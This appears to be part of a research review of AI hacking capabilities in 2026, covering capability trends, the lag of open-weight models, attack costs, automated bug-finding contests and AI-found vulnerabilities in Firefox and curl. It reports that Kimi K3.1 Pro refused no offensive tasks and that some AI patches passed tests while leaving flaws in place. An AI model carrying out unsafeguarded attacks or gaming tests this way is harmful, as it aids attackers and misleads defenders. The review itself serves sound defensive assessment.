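Epoch AI has measured the pace without using data on how long tasks take humans. Its Cyber Epoch Capabilities Index (Cyber-ECI) combines about fifteen hacking tests into one score for each model. Epoch estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty from all the published results. It can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests.

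Epoch AI's analysis draws on tests that include AISI's puzzles and simulated networks, Cybench, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and OpenAI's own tests. Most measure how well a model can build exploits, and only one concerns defence. Epoch adjusted some scores for tasks that may be impossible. ExploitGym's designers estimated that 60% to 70% of the software flaws in the test would let an attacker run code, so Epoch treated 65% as the highest possible score. It found that its results barely changed with any maximum of 50% or more.

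In June 2026, Epoch reported that Mythos Preview had reached its score about 7 months earlier than expected from the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Both models were very probably ahead, but the size of Mythos Preview's lead is uncertain.

Mythos Preview had two versions, which Epoch AI says partly explains why some observers argued it was no better than GPT-5.5. Some early comparisons used a preliminary version that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April.

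Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's networks and a test on smart contracts. These include the newest and hardest tests in the index, and few older models have been run on all of them. The trend before 2026 therefore rests largely on easier tests, and the size of the lead depends on how well the index links the easier tests to the harder ones. Epoch also had to leave out Mythos Preview's three completions of Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial network, because AISI had not published an average number of steps, so the index may slightly understate the model's ability.

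Defenders need to know whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend. Suppose the old trend would have produced some ability in 48 months. A single 7-month jump would shorten that to 41 months, while a doubled pace would shorten it to 24. The two possibilities look almost the same for the first few months and then diverge.

In May 2026, AISI said it was unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 represented a single jump in scores. Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5, fits that explanation better, because it was only modestly stronger than Mythos Preview on hacking tests when it was released in June. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests attacks from start to finish, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6% of its attempts, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%.

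Later results make a slowdown look unlikely. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did about two to four times as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the lower levels of Irregular's FrontierCyber test. But comparing two models on one test does not give a doubling time, and AISI had not published a newer estimate by late November. AISI also found a steeper trend at larger token budgets, so the doubling time may depend on how many tokens the testers allow.

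AISI also warns that its evidence does not establish how progress on the tests will carry over to defended, real-world systems.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Nobody can enforce safeguards on an open-weight model, so defenders can use how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones to roughly estimate how long they have before today's best hacking abilities are available without safeguards.

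Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding an earlier closed model with a similar score and comparing the release dates. In July 2026, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, shorter than in 2025. The 4-month figure comes from the puzzle results of GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai.

On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5 on the same network, although it matched Opus 4.5 on puzzles. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few networks. It also cannot tell whether the open models stopped because they lacked a hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long attack.

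CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, overtook GLM-5.2 within weeks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the best American models on two tests:

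| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench flaws on which the model ran its own code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps reached on The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 often got partway to an exploit but never finished one, so its 32% score makes it look closer to the leaders than it was.

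Kimi K3 did better on the simulated network. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, three months after UK AISI first reported that a closed model had done so. It averaged 17 steps, slightly more than the 16 that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached five months earlier. The most capable closed models completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from trying, and UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone tells it to and gives it access.

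The size of the lag depends heavily on the test, as the August 2026 results for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, show. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives Z.ai's own figures. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, where Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, but 54.4% on ExploitBench, where Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. On ExploitGym, with six hours per task, GLM-5.3 built 130 exploits, compared with 247 for Mythos 5.

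The near-tie on CyberGym means little, because most solutions on it only crash the program. The other two tests show a clear gap in turning flaws into exploits. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models 6 to 7 months behind in hacking, based on GLM-5.3's place in the Cyber-ECI. In May, Epoch had estimated that open models were about four months behind in general ability. AISI's and Epoch's ranges overlap but come from different tests, so the higher figure in October does not show that the gap widened after July.

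A constant lag can still mean a large difference in ability. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model five months behind has a time horizon about half as long as the leader's. With a doubling time of 2.9 months, its horizon is less than a third as long. But open models also reach any given level of ability sooner when the whole field speeds up.

When AISI published its July estimate, it could not say whether open models would also reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the model matched Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new simulated networks. These networks had stronger security measures than the earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level.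 Neither model completed the hardest of AISI's networks.

Mythos 5 came out four months before the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and five months before people could download Kimi. AISI therefore concludes that the lag between closed and freely available models has stayed about the same, while freely available models have become more capable. Anthropic has released stronger models since June, so matching Mythos 5 does not make Kimi K3.1 Pro as capable as the best closed models of December.

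Moonshot said it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive abilities before releasing it, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model still matched Mythos 5 in tests where Anthropic's safeguards were off. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks.

### What a run costs

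An attempt to attack a simulated network costs little, even with closed models. AISI calculated the price of a 100-million-token attempt, mainly from the rates the models' makers advertised in July 2026.

| Model | Cost of one 100-million-token attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

A low price per attempt is useful only if the model can succeed. DeepSeek V4-Pro could have made about 70 attempts for the price of one by Opus 4.6, but it did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. The comparison is fairer on puzzles that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, where GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

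Kimi K3.1 Pro can complete attacks on AISI's new networks, and Faisal puts its cost at about $42 per successful run. Computing costs would hardly be an obstacle for an attacker with access to a similar network that no one was monitoring.

Running such a model privately is more expensive. Moonshot says Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the class of models with three trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A model that large needs many specialized chips, so most users will have to rent them or pay a company that hosts the model. A hosting company can still look for misuse and cut off a customer, but a criminal group or state with its own hardware faces no such check.

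## Automated vulnerability-finding competitions

In most of the tests so far, the researchers chose the tasks, the software around the model and the number of attempts. In a competition, the organizers fix the rules in advance, and each entrant faces unfamiliar software, rival teams, a time limit and a budget. Entries lose points for running out of disk space as well as for failing to find flaws. Contest results are therefore better evidence of how a complete system would perform in practice, but it is harder to tell how much of that performance is due to the AI.

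### The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the first all-machine hacking tournament, the Cyber Grand Challenge. Brumley (2018), who led the winning team, recalls that over 100 American groups registered and seven reached the final in August 2016. Their machines played one another for 96 rounds in just over nine hours, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*.

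A referee sent every machine the same flawed programs. Each machine had to repair its own copies and produce inputs to compromise its rivals' copies. It also had to keep the programs running, because the organizers multiplied each score by availability. Communications of the ACM reports that a machine called Mayhem won the $2 million first prize, and that the top score was less than 11% above the lowest.

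*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) cites a competitor's simulation in which an entry that did nothing would have come third under the competition's scoring. This was presumably because it would not have broken its own programs by changing them.

Mayhem went on to play human teams in DEF CON's capture-the-flag contest, where it finished last of 15. In the final scores from the organizers, LegitBS (2016), it was only 2% below the 14th-placed team and 37% below the winners, and it was ahead of some human teams at several points. But Mayhem had already competed on the contest's operating system. According to student slides from Tufts University, the organizers had adopted the Cyber Grand Challenge's stripped-down system so that Mayhem could take part. Programs on that system could make only seven kinds of request to it, compared with hundreds on an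 ordinary operating system.

### The rules of the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), ran from 2023 to 2025. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, explains that the contest replaced the earlier simplified programs with real open-source software used in fields such as healthcare and energy. The machines looked for flaws and repaired them instead of attacking one another as they had before, and the rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second.

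Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK*. They had the official records and the code of all seven finalists. Many of these researchers competed in the contest or helped run it, and the winners, Team Atlanta, helped fund the study, so its praise for that team's engineering deserves some caution.

The scored part of the final used 24 open-source projects, including the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The projects ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. The organizers wrote most of the 63 planted flaws themselves, modelling them on real past flaws, so that no language model could have seen the answers in training. In 16 of the 48 tasks, entries had to search the whole project for flaws. In the other 32, they saw a recent change to the code and had to check whether it had introduced a flaw. Eight tasks contained no planted flaw,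 so any flaw an entry found there would be a real one.

| What an entry could submit | Points |
|---|---|
| A proof: an input that makes the program crash or otherwise misbehave | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether another tool's warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle that links submissions about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

An immediate submission earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. Wrong submissions reduced an entry's total for a task, though only slightly at low error rates. An entry lost 6% if half its submissions were right, and 13% if 40% were right.

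The organizers based the points on how much work a submission would save developers. A patch earned more than a proof that the flaw exists, because a patch fixes it. A correct bundle could earn the most because it spares developers much of the sorting through reports. A "proof" was usually just a crash, the stage that most models in the exploit-building tests reached easily, so even a perfect score would not have shown that an entry could take control of a system.

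### How the entries found and repaired flaws

All seven finalists relied on fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see which make it fail. Fuzzing needs few resources and no understanding of the program, but random changes rarely produce input in a valid format, such as a PDF file, so a fuzzer may never reach the code that reads it. A language model can work out the required format from the source code. Six teams had models write short programs that generated suitable inputs for the fuzzers.

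Five teams also had a model write inputs aimed at particular flaws, with help from debuggers and from program analysis, which traces how the parts of a program connect. Inputs that failed were often nearly right, so the teams passed them to the fuzzers to vary. Three teams also told the model which parts of the code the fuzzers had reached.

To patch a bug, a model looked for the cause of the crash and wrote a fix. Ordinary software then rebuilt the program and reran the input that had caused the crash, usually along with the project's own tests. If any of these steps failed, the model tried again.

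Zhang and colleagues later ran plain fuzzing on the planted flaws under laboratory conditions. It found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. Over half of the flaws therefore did not require language models. The finalists had between them found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing missed, so language models clearly helped. Some of these were behind complicated file formats, compression or encoded text, which a model can reason about. In 15 of the 22 cases, though, the entry had been shown the change that contained the flaw, which is a strong hint.

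### What the finalists achieved

The semifinal figures come from DARPA (2024), and those for the final come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Both sets combine all the teams' results.

| Result | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
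| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The 68% is the share of all 63 flaws that the teams patched, although DARPA describes it as the share of identified flaws. Of the flaws they found, the teams patched 68% in the semifinal and 80% in the final, so most of the improvement was in finding flaws.

Better AI was only part of the reason for the improvement. In the semifinal, a team could earn points for a patch only if its own entry had proved the flaw, and the organizers dropped this rule for the final. Each finalist also had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model credits, more than any of them used. No single entry came close to the combined total. Trail of Bits' second-placed entry found 28 flaws and patched 19, according to NYU's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big*.

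The real flaws matter more for judging what such systems can do outside a contest, because nobody planted them. Every finalist found at least one. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the teams patched 11 of the 18, all in Java programs and none in C. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched.

Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task and compared this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a "task" could be a proof, a patch, a verdict or a bundle. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which works out to about 2,360 successful tasks at $152 each, and they found only 72 different flaws by DARPA's count. Many of the successes were probably duplicates, since one malfunctioning entry submitted over 1,200 proofs of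 the same flaw. Dividing the total by 72 gives about $5,000 per flaw, which is a fairer figure to compare with a bounty, though it is too high for a single system because seven teams were doing the same work in parallel.

The final ranking depended heavily on reliability. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits. Two of Team Atlanta's closest rivals stopped scoring partway through, probably because one version of Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space. Theori, a security company, would have come second if it had not lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an entry combining only plain fuzzing with a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three if it had kept working throughout.

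Some patches passed the automatic tests but were still wrong. When the same researchers tried a general-purpose coding agent on the planted flaws, experts rejected 20 of the 53 patches that had passed every test. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The two leading finalists did better, but about a fifth of their patches were wrong. A defender who installed such patches without review could believe a flaw was fixed when it was not.

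### What became of the systems

The finalists had to release their systems as open-source software, and four did so on the day of the results. DARPA and its partner agency added $1.4 million in prizes for using the technology in critical infrastructure.

The competition systems have not been easy to adopt. They ran on clusters of rented machines with budgets of hundreds of dollars per task, while many open-source projects have a few volunteers and almost no money. Researchers at Georgia Tech have since started OSS-CRS, a project to make the systems easier to run and combine.

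Theori turned its contest experience into a commercial product, Xint Code. In December 2025 the product competed at zeroday.cloud, a contest in London where entrants had to demonstrate working exploits against widely used cloud software. *Zero‑Days in the Age of AI* (2025), a report by the organizer, Wiz, lists 11 successes in 13 attempts. Team Xint Code won, with successful attacks on the databases PostgreSQL, Redis and MariaDB. Four other entrants broke into Redis and two into PostgreSQL, but no one else broke into MariaDB.

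Theori's *Announcing Xint Code* (2025) states that the tool found the flaws "with zero human intervention". This claim is about discovery, but the team also needed working exploits to win. Still, the flaws were previously unknown ones in mature software, and each let an attacker run code on the database server, which is a considerably harder result than a crash in AIxCC.

### XBOW on HackerOne

HackerOne hosts companies' bug bounties and ranks the people who report flaws. In 2025, XBOW's testing tool became the first AI system to lead the American ranking, according to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*. TechSpot reports that the tool's score was nearly 25% higher than the closest human's. The tool had reported 285 vulnerabilities, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) reports that by August it also led the global rankings.

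XBOW's chief executive, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that staff chose each target and sometimes supplied login details, after which the tool worked alone. The tool confirmed suspected flaws with conventional software, because XBOW does not trust a language model to determine whether a flaw exists. Staff then checked the findings before submitting them, as HackerOne requires for reports from AI.

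None of this help got the tool past an obstacle during the search, so it found the flaws largely on its own. The ranking is weaker evidence of skill, because HackerOne awards points for the number of flaws as well as their severity, which favors a tool that can examine many sites without rest. A human hunter who works for a month on one very difficult flaw may be the better hacker and still rank lower. The companies had also invited people to test their systems, so the tool did not have to avoid being detected and removed.

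XBOW then turned to testing customers' software before release. In October 2026 it reported a harder feat, an AI-assisted attack on Chrome that combined three flaws and took six days to build (The Hacker News, *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model*, 2026). Google has fixed all three flaws.

### Pwn2Own in 2026

At Pwn2Own, contestants use zero-days to attack current versions of well-known products in front of the organizers. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that the May 2026 contest in Berlin produced 47 zero-days and paid out $1,298,250. The human team DEVCORE won with 50.5 points, twice as many as the runner-up.

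By then, human contestants were using AI too. TrendAI's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reports that all the contestants asked after their attacks had used language models at some stage, nearly all of them for the compulsory written report. Many had used coding agents to look for flaws and got a high rate of false alarms. Others had used AI mainly to build exploits, including ways to hide them from security software. Nobody mentioned having access to Mythos, so the Berlin results are probably weak evidence of what the strongest models of the time could have done.

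The number of flaws is also a poor measure of progress. The organizers received a record number of entries and had to turn some away, and then more contestants than expected withdrew.

Pwn2Own Ireland, in October, produced 98 zero-days, but in a different mix of products that included printers and smart-home devices. Gibson (2026), in *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*, reports that a Japanese team, Ikotas Labs, won by breaking into Google's Pixel 10 phone. Xint, a team that shares its name with Theori's tool, came second by attacking the same phone remotely, using a flaw that someone else had already reported. The team's name suggests that AI played a part, but its placing doesn't show how large a part.

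Pwn2Own's targets are harder than AIxCC's in one important way, because contestants need a working exploit against an up-to-date product. But they choose the product beforehand and can practice on their own copies for weeks. No security team watches the device during the contest, and the contestant wins as soon as the exploit works. At a hardened Tidewell, an intruder who had got that far would control one machine and would still have to reach the contracts before someone on duty noticed.

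## Flaws that AI has found in real software

The AI Cyber Challenge finalists found real flaws while looking for planted ones. Google was already using its agent Big Sleep to look for real flaws. In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers. SQLite's developers fixed it the day they heard about it, before the flaw reached an official release. In July 2025, Google reported a second SQLite flaw, which Big Sleep had found after Google's analysts saw signs that attackers were preparing to use it.

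### From single finds to hundreds

Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox over two weeks in February 2026. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, which Anthropic says is almost a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. The model reported its first flaw after twenty minutes. By the time Anthropic's staff had checked that flaw and sent it to Mozilla, the model had found fifty more ways to crash the code. It went through nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. According to Carlini and colleagues, all 112 described real bugs, though some did not affect security.

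Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Two of the bugs Mozilla describes were 15 and 20 years old.

Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. It had fixed 20 to 30 a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026. Outsiders reported 41 of the 423. Besides the 271, Mozilla's staff found another 111, about a third of them with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third by older methods such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore found nearly three quarters of the flaws fixed that month.

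The software around the model also contributed. Mozilla had tried GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in earlier years and got too many false alarms. It then built a system that requires the model to support each reported flaw with a test that anyone can rerun. With it, even Opus 4.6 found many previously unknown flaws. When Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview, it only had to swap in the new model.

Even with a high-severity flaw, an attacker usually still has to escape the browser's sandbox to get into someone's computer. Mozilla rates severity by the kind of crash a flaw causes and generally does not build exploits to check whether the flaw is exploitable. Some of the flaws did allow an escape from the sandbox, but when looking for those, the model could assume it had already taken over the process inside.

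Mozilla also looked at the model's failed attempts. Some years earlier, outside researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by similar routes, and Mozilla had changed the browser's design to block all such routes at once. In its logs, Mozilla found that Mythos Preview had tried these routes many times and failed. Unlike patching, a design change like this can protect a hardened target from flaws that nobody has found yet.

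### How a search runs

Like Anthropic, Mozilla runs many attempts in parallel on different files, each in its own temporary virtual machine. Most attempts find nothing important, and nobody can know in advance which will succeed, so the cost of the whole search matters more than the cost of the successful attempt. Carlini and colleagues ran about a thousand attempts on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for a total of under $20,000. They produced several dozen findings, the most serious of which was a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash machines over the network. The attempt that found this flaw cost less than $50.

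A standard checking tool automatically detects memory errors, so a model's guess cannot be mistaken for a finding. This is one reason Anthropic concentrated on memory flaws. Mistakes in a program's logic, such as letting the wrong user open a file, are harder to confirm because the program may appear to work normally.

Anthropic then pays outside security firms to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. In an early sample of 198 findings, the firms gave 89% the same severity rating as the model. But KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while the maintainers, the people who look after the software, gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers know how people use their software, so they are probably better judges of whether an attacker could reach a flaw in practice.

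Anthropic reports each flaw privately to the software's maintainers and gives them time to release a fix. It has committed to publishing the details within 135 days of the report. Until then, it publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which lets outsiders check later that Anthropic did not change its account.

Human checking of suspected flaws is the slowest step. By October 2026, Anthropic's models had reported over 29,000 suspected flaws in open-source software, but people had reviewed only about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The service, OSS Scanner, scans projects for free when their maintainers sign up, and moves much of the checking to those maintainers.

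### Project Glasswing and the effect of spending

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing together with Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The project gave companies and open-source developers access to the model so they could secure their software first. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June.

Epoch AI looked for AI's effect in public records by counting the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations had published. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch expected further increases because flaws often become public some time after they are found.

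This rise came when companies were suddenly spending far more on looking for flaws, so it does not show that Mythos Preview was much better at finding them than earlier models. An older model might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had its own programme, Daybreak. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI did a year's worth of its security testing in under three weeks.

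One of Anthropic's experiments partly answers this objection. Carlini and colleagues gave several models one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused at most about 275 crashes, almost all of them in the two least serious grades. Mythos Preview caused 595 in those two grades and took full control of ten programs. It therefore caused at least twice as many crashes as either of the others with the same number of attempts. But an attempt with a stronger model may cost more, so the advantage per dollar could be smaller.

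The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and criticizes Anthropic for withholding the details. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview may be as good as an elite human researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good. It sees clearer improvements in the model's fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. The experiment with 7,000 entry points suggests a larger difference than Schneier allows, though it comes from Anthropic, which sells the model.

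### Repeated searches of curl

curl, a tool for transferring data, is a good test case because it is on billions of devices and people have checked its code unusually thoroughly. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, describes what happened when someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned its 178,000 lines of code in May. Stenberg founded curl and is still one of its lead developers. The model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

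Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. But other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for perhaps a dozen vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview was therefore searching code whose easier flaws had already been fixed. The result is good evidence that AI could find flaws well before Mythos, but a poor comparison of the models.

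Later searches complicated the picture:

| Search in 2026 | Flaws reported | Vulnerabilities that curl accepted |
|---|---|---|
| May, Mythos Preview | 5 | 1, low severity |
| August, Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security | None | None |
| Late August, AISLE | 29 | 6 within days, all low severity |
| September, Anthropic's OSS Scanner | At least 1 | 1, high severity |
| November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 | 5, all low severity |

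AISLE is a start-up that builds AI tools for finding and fixing flaws. In *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, Fort (2026), who works there, presents the August result as a victory for specialized systems over general models. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but curl's team decided which flaws counted, and Stenberg had announced the empty results before AISLE started. Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) reports that AISLE's tools had led to 35 published curl vulnerabilities by October, more than any other group or person.

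Three weeks after Mythos found nothing in curl, Anthropic's scanner found the program's first high-severity flaw since October 2023. The flaw could let a malicious server run code on the machine of someone uploading a file. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, considers the chance of a successful attack slim, because several unusual conditions have to hold at once, and a crash is much more likely. When a leading model finds nothing, a program may therefore still have serious flaws, even if it is as well tested as curl.

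*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that 41 of the November scan's 45 findings were real problems, but curl's team classed 36 of those as ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. Following the advice in one report would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which somewhat lowered the share of findings it accepted.

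AISLE has also argued that finding flaws does not require a leading model. According to Epoch, the company claims that some small open-weight models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If so, attackers did not have to wait for a model like Mythos. But recognizing a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, where a model must also choose where to look and reject a lot of harmless code that looks suspicious.

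### A record number of vulnerabilities

The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 vulnerabilities added to the public CVE catalogue in 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for vulnerabilities.

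Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and VulnCheck reports that this share has stayed stable. But if the number of recorded flaws doubles and the share stays the same, the number exploited also doubles, from under 700 to about 1,400.

Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports figures from Talos, Cisco's research group. Recorded vulnerabilities rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose 37%. Microsoft published 1,415 vulnerability notices in October, up from about 100 a month before June, and attackers had already exploited only one of the flaws.

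All these figures cover only the attacks that somebody noticed. The flaws they include also vary widely in importance, and a team can raise the total by reporting more minor ones, without making anyone less safe. The increase in exploited flaws is therefore a better guide to the danger than the 100,000. Exploitation has risen on either count, but attackers still use far fewer flaws than researchers find.

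### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic keeps a public record of what its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, it listed 37,966 "candidates", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94.2% to be real. That percentage does not cover the five sixths of candidates the firms had not reviewed, and it includes flaws that maintainers already knew about or did not intend to fix.

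VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) harshly criticizes this record. VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the detailed ledger. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers without being marked as fixed.

Anthropic (2026) gives a higher number of repairs on the same date, 629. KIberblick explains that this includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, while only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The larger figure is the better measure of how many flaws maintainers have repaired. The May figures in this table come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*:

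| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a fix | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws without a fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of flaws without a fix tripled, even though the share with one doubled. Some of the unfixed reports are probably false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an outside check. Many were also only a few weeks old in November.

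Anthropic uses "duplicate" in its ledger for a flaw that its own models found twice, and puts flaws that others already knew about under "withdrawn". The ledger has 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn flaws. VulnCheck also takes the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws first, but that seems to be a misreading.

The review by VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, leaves out flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft find and repair in their own products, because those flaws do not appear in the ledger. Mozilla's 271 fixes in one release are more than the ledger's 217, which suggests how much a count based on the ledger can miss. Over 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort.

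curl shows the strain on a smaller team. By May it was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. In October the project decided that anyone reporting a low- or medium-severity flaw should do so in public, so that more people could help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, describes this as a survival strategy and does not expect the flood to ease for several months. Public reports also let attackers read about a minor flaw before curl has fixed it, which is a reasonable risk only if the flaws really are minor.

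AI has not removed this bottleneck by writing fixes. Stenberg found some of the scanner's proposed patches almost exactly right, but people had to write most of the fixes. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair six serious and complex vulnerabilities under varying conditions. Both models usually left some route to the flaw open or changed how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the cause in place. Six difficult flaws are too few to give a general success rate, but the AI Cyber Challenge patches failed in the same ways.

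### Whether discovery favours attack or defence

A vulnerability is useful to an attacker only until the target's owner installs a fix. Until then, a hardened company's copy of the software has the same flaw as a neglected company's, although the hardened company may have other protections around it. Finding a flaw can therefore help either attackers or defenders, depending on who finds it first and how quickly the owner installs the fix.

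Timothée Chauvin, who worked with Epoch AI on its analysis of Mythos, argues that AI discovery will eventually favour defence. In the past, attackers and defenders each had time to examine only a small part of the world's software, so they rarely found the same flaws, and an attacker's discoveries usually stayed secret and usable. Fuzzing did not change this much, because it takes a lot of work to set up and covers many important programs poorly. AI can search almost any code with little preparation. If defenders use it to find nearly all the flaws, attackers will have hardly any left to use. Developers can eventually search new code before they release it.

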